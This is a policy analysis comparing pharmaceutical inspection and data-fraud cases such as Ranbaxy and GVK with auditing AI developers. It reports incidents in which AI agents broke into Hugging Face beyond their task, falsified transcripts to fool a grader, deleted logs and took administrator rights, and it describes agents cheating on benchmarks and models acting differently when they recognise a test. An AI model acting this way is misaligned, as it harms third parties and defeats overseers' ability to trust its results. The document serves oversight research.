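An inspector who needs a visa has to tell the host government that she is coming. An FDA official explained in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) that visas were one reason the agency gave notice at all. In China, a new visa procedure, travel restrictions and new laws on espionage and national security slowed the pilot, and FDA staff told GAO that they worried about arbitrary enforcement of those laws. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official permission. A plant manager could cite that law in good faith or as an excuse, and an inspector would have trouble telling which.

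The FDA's own threat to block imports is also limited, because Americans need the drugs. In December 2022 it put the Indian company Sun Pharmaceutical's factory in Halol, Gujarat, on import alert, but exempted 14 of the factory's products on certain conditions. Regulators grant such exemptions when they fear a shortage would harm patients more than drugs from a doubtful plant would. The FDA faced a similar choice in the earlier heparin crisis. Baxter supplied about half of the country's heparin, and the FDA at first let some of its vials stay in use because hospitals could not have replaced them at once. The manufacturer of a scarce drug therefore has less to fear from failing an inspection than one whose customers can buy elsewhere.

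### What an inspector would examine at an AI company

A drug inspector can watch a worker clean a tank on the factory floor, but an AI inspector who visited a data centre would learn little beyond how well it is guarded. The developer may also rent the data centre from a cloud company somewhere else. The inspector would do most of the work in the developer's offices, using a terminal with access to the company's internal records and interviewing staff privately, one at a time.

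| What the inspector examines | What it can reveal | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Release records, and fingerprints taken from the servers that answer customers | Which version customers are using and when it last changed | Is the tested model the one in use? |
| Logs of every test run, including abandoned ones | Whether the published score was the only one | Are the results true and complete? |
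| Training records, including data sources and saved versions | How the developer built the model, and whether test questions were in its training data | Was the model built as described? Are the results true? |
| Logs of internal deployment, meaning use inside the company | Who uses versions without filters, and for what | Is the model used as described? |
| Security controls on the weights | Who can copy them, and whether anybody would notice | Is the model guarded as described? |
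| Engineers and testers, interviewed separately | Runs and incidents missing from the records | Are the results complete? Is the model used as described? |

Some of the best checks would compare records that different people keep for different purposes. Suppose the log of tests lists 40 runs that should have taken about 2,000 hours of chip time, while the accounts show that the testing team used 3,100. The extra 1,100 hours may have an innocent explanation, such as crashed runs, but the inspector can ask about them. Drug inspectors similarly compare the raw materials a plant bought with the tablets it says it made. A developer that wanted to hide a bad batch of tests would have to falsify both records consistently, which is harder with an afternoon to prepare than with 12 weeks.

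An unannounced inspection would help less in checking facts that change slowly. A developer could not redo a months-long training run before inspectors arrived, although it could delete the run's records.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list what an outside auditor would need, including access to the model's internals, the training process, how the company divides its computing power, records of its decisions and interviews with staff. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model that the company guards badly or uses carelessly can do harm even if no customer ever uses it. To protect trade secrets, they suggest much the same safeguards as Charnock and colleagues, with only a few auditors reading the most sensitive material.

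Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would affect the findings.

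No drug inspection meets that last standard, even though refusing one carries a legal penalty. FDA inspectors spend days or perhaps a week or two in a plant that runs all year, and skilled fraud can survive several visits. AAL-2 looks closer to a good FDA inspection. The proposal goes further than the FDA by having auditors attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Continuous automated checks would cover whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of the model behind the API. The FDA has had less need of this because a tablet press changes less often than an AI model.

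A government with a large market could copy the 2012 rule almost word for word, treating a model as unsafe and banning its sale if the developer delays, denies or limits an inspection. The rule would be simple to administer because officials would have to prove only that the developer had obstructed the inspection. But it would be only as strong as the government's willingness to do without the model. Ministries and hospitals that had built their systems around one developer's model would ask for an exemption, as they do for scarce drugs, though their case would be weaker if a rival offered a close substitute.

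The developer's own government could still obstruct an inspection. The American export controls of June 2026 would have denied a British or EU inspector access to Anthropic's newest models. In China, an inspector would face the visa, espionage and data laws that the FDA already struggles with, and the Chinese government regards AI as more sensitive than generic drugs.

### The Hugging Face break-in

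The closest thing so far to a for-cause inspection of an AI developer took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using software tools. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of them to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and had meant to keep them apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was then calling for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, the news site The Decoder reported. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate this one.

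The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The questions covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they hid it. OpenAI set the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July.

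OpenAI had said publicly that its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, and that they got further into OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but METR could not investigate either. METR also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. By contrast, an FDA inspector on a for-cause visit can usually follow a problem into other parts of the plant. The European Commission has since made its own inquiries.

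Within the agreed scope, METR had unusually deep access. It eventually received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its unedited written reasoning. The investigators also talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data.

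The investigators discovered by random sampling that their first data were incomplete. OpenAI had initially supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the author of only three of those, so most of the relevant transcripts had to be missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the selection held roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search they could understand. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and nearly all the rest to a particular agent. METR estimated that it now had a little over 90 per cent of the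 agents' activity on the board.

The check worked because METR had two sets of records that should have matched. It did not require OpenAI to have chosen the transcripts well or honestly, though it still relied on a copy of the message board that also came from OpenAI.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had joined the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale to the public. An outside evaluator who tested only OpenAI's products would not have tested the main model involved.

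ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible by the permitted method, and agents given one of these looked for ways to cheat. Their written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises were scored. Many recognised that this was outside their task but carried on. METR's search found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none of those did so.

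The investigators could not query the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used that model, and it allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. OpenAI had the right to delete any non-public information from the published version, but METR states on the first page that the text discloses every deletion important to its conclusions. The agents' earlier messages were lost on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software that carried them while fixing a security hole. METR saw one transcript from before that date and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the missing messages contained nothing critical.

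METR worked by invitation, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in. They wrote that this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An FDA inspector has less reason to worry about losing future access. METR's investigation had some of the access but little of the breadth that Brundage and colleagues call for at AAL-2, and it still relied on OpenAI's statements at important points.

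The FDA has too few people to inspect more than 4,600 sites. METR had only one company to visit, but it had far too much to read, since a single transcript could run to millions of words or word fragments. It gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the participants in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. Relying on them has the same weakness as relying on an interpreter paid by the plant under inspection, and it will be hard to avoid as long as no human team can read the records unaided.

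Agents also falsified the record in at least 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent of the total. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they were practising how to fool it. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Agents also deleted logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. The message board was less secure. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so METR could say only that tampering was unlikely.

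## Falsified records: Ranbaxy, GVK Biosciences and false evidence about models

An inspector reading a laboratory notebook sees only what someone chose to write in it, so drug regulators have detailed rules on how companies must make and keep records to ensure data integrity. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) defines data integrity as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data. Under this guidance, data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original (or a true copy) and accurate.

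A record is attributable if it identifies the person who did the work. If five analysts share one login, nobody can tell which of them changed a result. A record is legible if a later reader can make out every entry, including the mistakes, so an analyst who covers a figure with correction fluid breaks the rule even if the new figure is right. A contemporaneous record is made when the work is done, so a technician who enters Monday's temperatures on Friday is too late. The original is the first record anyone made. An analyst who notes a weight on scrap paper, copies it into the notebook and throws away the scrap has destroyed the original. A record is accurate if it matches what happened, so a test result for a sample that never existed is inaccurate.

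Complete records matter most for instruments whose output the analyst can adjust. A chromatograph separates a drug sample into its ingredients and draws each one as a peak. An analyst can make an impurity's peak look smaller by moving the baseline. The FDA therefore expects an audit trail, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted each result and when. The log should also include aborted runs. People responsible for the results should not be able to alter files and settings. The FDA also prohibits "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until the sample passes. If a bad batch has a one-in-five chance of passing a single test by luck, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least one of five.

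### Ranbaxy, 2004 to 2013

In August 2004 Rajinder Kumar, the head of research at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, asked an engineer named Dinesh Thakur to find out how much of the company's test data was false. Inspectors from the World Health Organization had just examined tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs at an outside laboratory and found identical results for different patients. Eban (2013), in *Dirty medicine*, reconstructed the events that followed, using more than 1,000 confidential documents as well as interviews with employees and regulators.

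Thakur's team compared the company's own data with what it had sent to regulators. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight of its 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000. In some American applications, it had described small development batches as the much larger ones the FDA required. Company scientists told the team that managers had ordered them to test brand-name drugs in place of Ranbaxy's own. Kumar told a committee of the board that more than 200 products in more than 40 countries rested partly on fabricated data. He resigned within two days and later said that the board and senior managers had not supported him. Thakur left in April 2005.

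The FDA inspected Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in December 2004 and found nothing wrong. In August 2005 Thakur wrote under a false name to regulators in several countries, who did not reply, and then to the FDA's commissioner, whose staff arranged a call. The agency gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice of its next visit, and Thakur warned that senior managers had moved into the plants to produce missing documents. But the inspectors now knew where to look, and in five days at Paonta Sahib they found that staff routinely discarded raw data. Samples for shelf-life tests sat in climate chambers with no logbook to identify them.

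The remaining steps took years. Most of the dates below come from the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*.

| Date | Step | Time since Thakur's first letter |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | FDA inspects Paonta Sahib | 6 months |
| June 2006 | Warning letter; FDA stops considering new applications from the plant | 10 months |
| February 2007 | Armed investigators search Ranbaxy's American headquarters | 1 year 6 months |
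| September 2008 | Import alert on two plants, covering 30 drugs | 3 years 1 month |
| February 2009 | FDA invokes its Application Integrity Policy | 3 years 6 months |
| January 2012 | Justice Department files a consent decree | 6 years 5 months |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleads guilty | 7 years 9 months |

The FDA approved 11 of the 30 drugs in the import alert after Thakur first contacted the agency. One official told him that a drug had been approved before he made contact, so only actual proof of fraud could reverse its approval.

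The Application Integrity Policy shifts the burden of proof to the company. The FDA normally relies on an applicant's data unless it finds a reason not to. Under the policy, it stops reviewing applications that depend on a suspect site until the company shows that the data are true. The agency had used the policy against only a handful of drug companies before Ranbaxy. Its letter accused Ranbaxy of submitting "untrue statements of material fact", according to *Ranbaxy's Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility* (Karst, 2009), published the same day.

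The policy covered only the Paonta Sahib plant. Ranbaxy had applied to make a generic version of Lipitor, the cholesterol drug, at an Indian plant that the FDA later blacklisted. It moved the work to a factory in the United States, and the FDA approved the drug in November 2011. Sales in the first six months were $600 million.

Ranbaxy settled in 2013 for $500 million. Its American subsidiary admitted three felony violations of drug law and four counts of knowingly making false statements to the FDA. It agreed to pay a $130 million fine and forfeit $20 million, according to BioSpace's *Ranbaxy Laboratories Pays $500 Million to Settle Long-Running Production Scandal*, and the other $350 million settled civil claims. Prosecutors charged no executives. Under the consent decree, Ranbaxy also had to hire outside auditors, withdraw any application that contained false data and set up an office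 of data reliability, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. The FDA later used the decree to stop two more of the company's Indian plants from supplying Americans, in September 2013 and January 2014, without starting a new case.

### GVK Biosciences and Synapse Labs

Many drug companies pay a contractor to run their trials, so one dishonest contractor can put false data into dozens of customers' files. GVK Biosciences, in Hyderabad, ran bioequivalence studies for makers of generic drugs. In these studies, volunteers usually take the generic and the original at different times, and a laboratory compares how much of the drug reaches the blood. Staff also check each volunteer's heart with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of its electrical signal.

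In May 2014 an inspector from the French medicines agency, ANSM, concluded that in nine studies GVK's staff had passed off one person's electrocardiograms as those of other volunteers. The shape and spacing of heartbeats differ between people, and even between two recordings of the same person, so matching recordings under different names are very unlikely to be genuine.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug regulation in the EU, found that the manipulation had gone on for at least five years and involved several members of staff. According to EMA's *GVK Biosciences*, the agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicine and keeping about 300 others on the market because companies had data for them from elsewhere. Two strengths of one tablet count separately, so the 700 covered a smaller number of different drugs. The European Commission made the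 suspensions binding in July 2015. A country could keep a medicine on sale if patients there had no alternative, and the manufacturer then had 12 months to supply new data.

Outsourcing-Pharma's *Europe's response "disproportionate" says GVK Biosciences* (2014) reported that GVK called the response "highly disproportionate". The company denied that the tracings came from a single volunteer, citing four independent cardiologists, and argued that ECGs had no direct relevance to the quality of drug testing. It also objected to extending findings from nine trials to every study at the site, according to RAPS's *European Regulatory Roundup*.

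GVK was right that a heart tracing does not show whether a generic matches the original. But *EU regulators disapprove GVK Bio's clinical trials* (domain-b, 2014) noted that the employees under suspicion had also worked on other parts of the trials, and a regulator has little reason to trust blood samples handled by someone who fabricates heart tracings. The EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work, but it did not need any because the burden of proof lay with the manufacturers, as in the sintilimab case.

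GVK lost business before the EU had reached a decision. By December 2014 its chief executive said it had won no contracts since the summer, customers had cancelled orders worth about $7.9 million, and it was running 6 or 7 trials a month instead of 15 to 20. In August 2015 the Indian government put off trade talks with the EU in protest at the suspensions, Business Standard reported.

A more recent case followed a similar course. Spanish inspectors visited Synapse Labs, a contractor in Pune, in November 2020 and November 2022. They found irregular study data, poor documentation and inadequate data management systems. The EMA then reviewed more than 400 medicines that Synapse had tested for EU companies, according to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*. It found no adequate evidence from other sources for most of them. The Commission issued its binding decision on 24 May 2024, eighteen months after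 the second inspection, and national authorities could postpone suspending critical medicines for up to two more years.

### How investigators find false records

The Ranbaxy case shows how much an insider can help inspectors. FDA inspectors passed the company's Paonta Sahib plant in 2004 but found serious violations there 14 months later, probably mainly because Thakur had told them what to look for. He had also warned them that the company fabricated documents overnight, so FDA staff recommended that inspectors collect documents on the day they asked for them.

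Raw electronic records are harder to fake than a summary, because a forger has to produce every intermediate file with plausible timestamps and authors. Kathy Spreen, who joined Ranbaxy's American office in 2004, asked colleagues in India for the data behind some test results. They repeatedly promised to send the data but never did.

Spreen had become suspicious because the graphs of Ranbaxy's drugs in the bloodstream exactly matched those for the brand-name versions. Even two batches of the same drug normally give slightly different readings, and people who invent data often leave out this variation. Austrian and German inspectors likewise found that samples from different patients were "exceptionally similar" at Panexcell, a contractor in Mumbai, according to CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies*.

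A contractor's customer sees only its own study, but an inspector at the contractor's premises can compare several customers' records and detect copying that no single file would reveal.

Inspectors who have no tip or oddity to follow have to sample. Suppose that 5 per cent of a laboratory's records are false and an inspector checks 50 at random. The chance that all 50 are genuine is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, so she has about a 92 per cent chance of picking at least one false record.

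That calculation assumes that the inspector can draw from all the records and will recognise any false one she draws. If the company removes the false records before she chooses, she has no chance of finding one, however many she checks. METR faced a milder version of this problem when OpenAI's first selection of transcripts proved incomplete. If the inspector has all the records but recognises only one false record in five, each draw has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the fraud, and 50 draws give her about a 39 per cent chance.

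Copied records are even harder to catch by sampling, because each looks genuine on its own. If a clinic has 1,000 heart tracings and 50 of them are copies, each of a different original in the set, an inspector who picks 50 at random has only about a 12 per cent chance of drawing both a copy and its original. A computer that compares all 1,000 with one another would find every exact copy.

### Testing one model and releasing another

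When Ranbaxy tested a brand-name drug in place of its own, the file misstated which drug the laboratory had tested, but every measurement in it could be accurate. An AI developer can do the same by submitting one version of a model for testing and releasing another.

Meta came close to this in April 2025, when it released the weights of its model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranking belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but not prominently. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer. The released version later ranked 32nd. Outsiders could see the mismatch because they had the released weights and could compare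 the answers. With a closed model, they would need other evidence, such as cryptographic proof of which model the evaluator had tested.

The same episode illustrates selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, counted 27 private versions that Meta tried on the leaderboard before the release. Cohere competes with Meta, and LMArena disputed parts of the paper, but choosing the best of many results inflates the score regardless of who counted them. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. A drug laboratory would have to keep all 27 results and justify leaving any out.

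### Agents that cheat on tests

A test result can be false even when the developer is honest, because the model itself can cheat. CAISI, which the US government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, built an AI tool to search the logs of its past tests for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, whether or not the model breaks an explicit rule.

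Sometimes agents searched the internet for the answers to hacking exercises, or were asked to fix faulty software and instead switched off the checks that would have revealed the fault. The most common form of cheating occurred in CVE-Bench, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a server through a particular weakness. Some agents flooded the server with traffic until it crashed, and the automatic grader counted this as a success. This accounted for 4.8 per cent of the logs, compared with 0.3 per cent or less for each kind of cheating on the two other benchmarks. These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. If a model appears to solve 30 per cent of the exercises and 5 points of that come from crashing servers, its real score is 25 per cent.

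Other evaluators have found higher rates. In 2025 METR reported that o3, an OpenAI model, had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When asked in one task to make a program run faster, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, described how the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent.

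The clearest experiment is *ImpossibleBench* (2025), in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered programming exercises so that the automatic checks contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one version of the exercises, and more capable models generally cheated more. A rising score may therefore partly reflect a growing ability to cheat, and somebody has to read the transcripts to find out.

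Even reading the transcripts may not be enough. Those that agents falsified in the Hugging Face incident were attributable, contemporaneous and original, but inaccurate.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

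A model that recognises a test makes the result misleading only if it then acts differently. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of such actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it believed it was in a test and more if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

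Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model's output included a suspicion that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this suspicion, it misbehaved more in some tests. Outside evaluators need white-box access to repeat that experiment, and foreign evaluators seldom have it for closed models.

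By early 2026 the problem was affecting what outside evaluators could conclude. Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release but gave no formal assessment, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be little evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. In March Anthropic described the same model's behaviour on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two questions, after long searches failed, the model guessed that the question came from a benchmark, identified the benchmark, and then found and decrypted the answer key.

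A tablet dissolves at the same rate whether or not an inspector is watching, so if the laboratory tests the right tablet properly and records the result honestly, the result is sound. People committed every fraud at Ranbaxy and GVK, and regulators could deal with it by controlling what people did with samples and records. But an AI developer can follow all of those rules and still report a misleading result, because its model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Repeating the test does not help much, since the model may detect the second test as easily as the first.

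The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 is a closer comparison than anything in medicine. Software in the company's diesel cars detected the standard laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. But engineers had written that software on purpose. Researchers caught the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI evaluators can try the equivalent by building tests from real users' requests or by comparing test results with logs of actual use. The developer holds those logs, but an evaluator abroad can at least send some of its questions through ordinary customer accounts, so that neither the developer nor the model can easily tell them from normal traffic.

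### Penalties that could reach a foreign developer

The United States could punish Ranbaxy because the company had an American subsidiary, more than $1 billion a year in American sales and new drugs awaiting approval. A country could punish an AI developer with similar ties in the same way. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines on developers that give the Commission misleading information. But if a developer posts its weights online and has no office or customers in the evaluator's country, courts there have nothing to seize.

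Fines may not deter a large developer. Ranbaxy's settlement was less than the first six months' sales of its generic Lipitor, although sales are not profit. The Application Integrity Policy is a better precedent in that it costs the regulator little and takes effect without a trial. A government could announce that, after a false statement, it would ignore all test results from that developer until an outside auditor had checked them. The penalty would matter only if the developer valued the government's acceptance, for instance because ministries could not buy a model without it. It should also cover the whole company, because a developer penalized for only one product could move its business to a part of the company still in good standing, as Ranbaxy did with generic Lipitor.

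GVK's case suggests a less direct route. The EU suspended products that belonged to GVK's customers, and new customers stayed away. Companies that build medical or banking software on a foreign model could likewise lose permission to sell that software if the evidence about the model turned out to be false. These companies are within the government's legal reach, and the risk would give them a strong reason to demand better evidence from the developer. Losing permission would be hard on companies that had acted in good faith, as the EU's suspensions were on some of GVK's customers. India reacted to the suspensions by postponing a meeting, which suggests that a developer's home government might also retaliate, probably more strongly if the developer were a leading AI company.

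### Whistleblowers across borders

Thakur received about $48.6 million from the settlement, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the US government and keep a share of what the government recovers. The law worked even though most of the fraud took place in India, but it did not protect Thakur there. He had already lost his job when he contacted the FDA, he paid for a 24-hour guard outside his house, and he had no lawyer until 2007.

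An AI engineer could in principle bring the same kind of suit if a developer used false test results to sell a model to an American agency. Someone who wanted to warn a foreign evaluator would have less legal protection. California's SB-53 protects certain employees of large developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list foreign regulators. The EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office opened an encrypted channel for them in November 2025. A French court could help someone dismissed by a company in Paris for making such a report. It could do little for someone in San Francisco, who might also be sued for breach of confidence, and even less for someone in Hangzhou, where giving company data to a foreign government could be a crime.

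A foreign evaluator can still make a disclosure more useful. Regulators ignored Thakur's first letters, which he had deliberately written in broken English and without much detail. If an evaluator had technical staff who answered anonymous messages and knew which log or test run to ask about, it could establish more quickly whether a source is genuine. It could then ask the developer precise questions without revealing that it had a source.

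## The EU–US agreement to accept each other's drug plant inspections

Before 2017, American and European inspectors sometimes visited the same drug factory in the same year, even when it had a good record, according to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023). Plants in India and China could go for years without a visit. Mutual recognition could end this duplication. It is a binding agreement under which two authorities accept each other's inspections after each has assessed the other. For example, the FDA can use Italian inspectors' findings about a factory in Milan, where the Italian medicines agency has power and the FDA has none. The United States and the EU first agreed to do this in 1998, but the arrangement did not work for human medicines in every EU country until 2019.

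### Why the 1998 agreement stalled

The first agreement was a trade deal with six annexes, one covering drug plants and others covering goods such as telecommunications equipment and pleasure boats. The drug annex, *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)*, gave the FDA and the regulators of the EU's then 15 member countries three years from December 1998 to decide whether their systems were equivalent. Equivalent meant similar enough that each side could tell from the other's inspection report whether a plant met its own rules. After the three years, each side would normally endorse the other's reports.

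The two sides never fully carried this out. Eight months into the three years, the FDA had a list of about 30 criteria but had not worked out how to apply them, or which features of its own system a European regulator would need to share, according to GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999). The parties had also not agreed on a definition of good manufacturing practice. The annex printed an American definition and a European one, with a note that the merger of the two was tentative, and in June 1999 the parties settled the matter by assigning one paragraph to each side. FDA officials did not think the lack of a shared definition mattered much, since they planned to compare inspection systems rather than definitions.

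The FDA also expected the assessments to cost about $10 million by the end of fiscal 2002, mostly for some 125 staff-years of work. It estimated that it had already spent $3 million, but because it did not track its staff's time, that figure relied heavily on what participants remembered.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2000) called the criteria "strikingly vague" and thought they were too easy to meet. One criterion was whether a regulator had the authority to inspect. The group said that many if not all European regulators surely had it, and that the FDA should ask how many inspections they made, how long these lasted and whether similar violations drew similar penalties. It also worried that Americans, who could request inspection reports from the FDA under freedom-of-information law, might not be able to get them from a foreign regulator.

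Two other obstacles lasted longer, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017). The FDA was unsure that every national regulator in the EU was competent, and this became critical in 2004, when ten more countries joined, most of them formerly communist. The two sides also disagreed about trade secrets. An inspection report can describe a manufacturing process in detail, and the FDA blacked out such passages before sending a report to Europe. According to the US National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), so much was missing that regulators who wanted to rely on FDA reports could not. In 2012 Congress let the FDA share certain trade secrets with a foreign government if the agency first certified that the government could protect them and obtained its written promise to do so.

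### How the 2017 agreement works

The EU and the United States announced an amended annex in March 2017. They had negotiated it as part of a much larger trade pact and kept it when talks on that pact stalled. The *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, published by the US Trade Representative, replaces the 30 or so criteria with seven, all of which concern the regulator rather than any particular factory. A regulator must have the legal power to inspect against a GMP standard, manage conflicts of interest ethically, and be able to evaluate and reduce risks. It must properly oversee the plants in its territory, and have enough resources and use them. Its inspectors must be trained to recognise practices that could harm patients, and it must have the means to protect the public from bad drugs.

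When a regulator passes the assessment, the United States calls it "capable" and the EU calls it "equivalent". It can pass without having procedures identical to the assessor's. The EU had to assess only the FDA, while the FDA had to assess 28 regulators, because each EU country has its own inspectors and some freedom in how it applies EU law.

The EU already audited its national inspectorates, and from 2014 FDA staff observed these audits, so the FDA did not rely on what the regulators wrote about themselves. The auditors watch inspectors at work in a real plant and check the regulator against 78 indicators, based on those of an international scheme that more than 50 regulators belong to. Each regulator then sent the FDA the audit report, a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest, four inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors who had carried out those four inspections,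 its written procedures and a list of the plants it oversaw. The FDA had 70 days to decide once it had everything in English. It had two assessment teams, so it could deal with only two regulators at a time.

Suppose the Italian agency has inspected a factory near Milan that exports tablets to the United States. If the FDA asks for the report, the agency must send it within 30 days. Under Article 8.5 of the annex, accepting the report means relying on its "factual findings". If the Italians write that the air filters in one room were four months overdue for replacement, the FDA treats that as established, but it does not have to agree with them that the company's promise to replace the filters is good enough. Their penalties also differ. A statement of non-compliance from an EU regulator stops the plant from selling its products in the EU, whereas an FDA warning letter is formally only a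 notice of violations.

If the report leaves a question open, the FDA can ask the Italian agency to inspect again, giving its reasons and the specific issues to examine. The agency has 15 days to say whether it will do so by the requested date. If it declines, the FDA can inspect the plant itself, and the Italian agency may join. The FDA can also reject an individual report, for example because it contains serious inconsistencies or because defective tablets have turned up in American pharmacies. It can suspend its recognition of the Italian agency without the EU's consent if it gives objective reasons in writing. Under the 1998 annex, such disputes had to go through joint committees first.

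Article 18 preserves each side's right to inspect any plant in the other's territory, so the FDA gave up none of its powers by signing. These inspections are supposed to be exceptional, and the visiting authority must notify the other side in writing beforehand. The FDA can also check whether the regulators it has recognised remain competent, because each must be audited every five or six years and the FDA may observe the audit.

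The negotiators also agreed that the annex would lapse on 15 July 2019 unless the FDA had by then assessed every EU regulator that submitted its papers on time. The FDA recognised the first group in November 2017 and the last regulator, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019. It limited some of these recognitions. According to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, Slovakia's covers only chemically synthesised ingredients for drugs taken by mouth, made in a plant that produces nothing else, and Malta's excludes sterile drugs, among other things. These limits let the FDA recognise a regulator without relying on it to inspect every kind of drug plant.

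### Results since 2017

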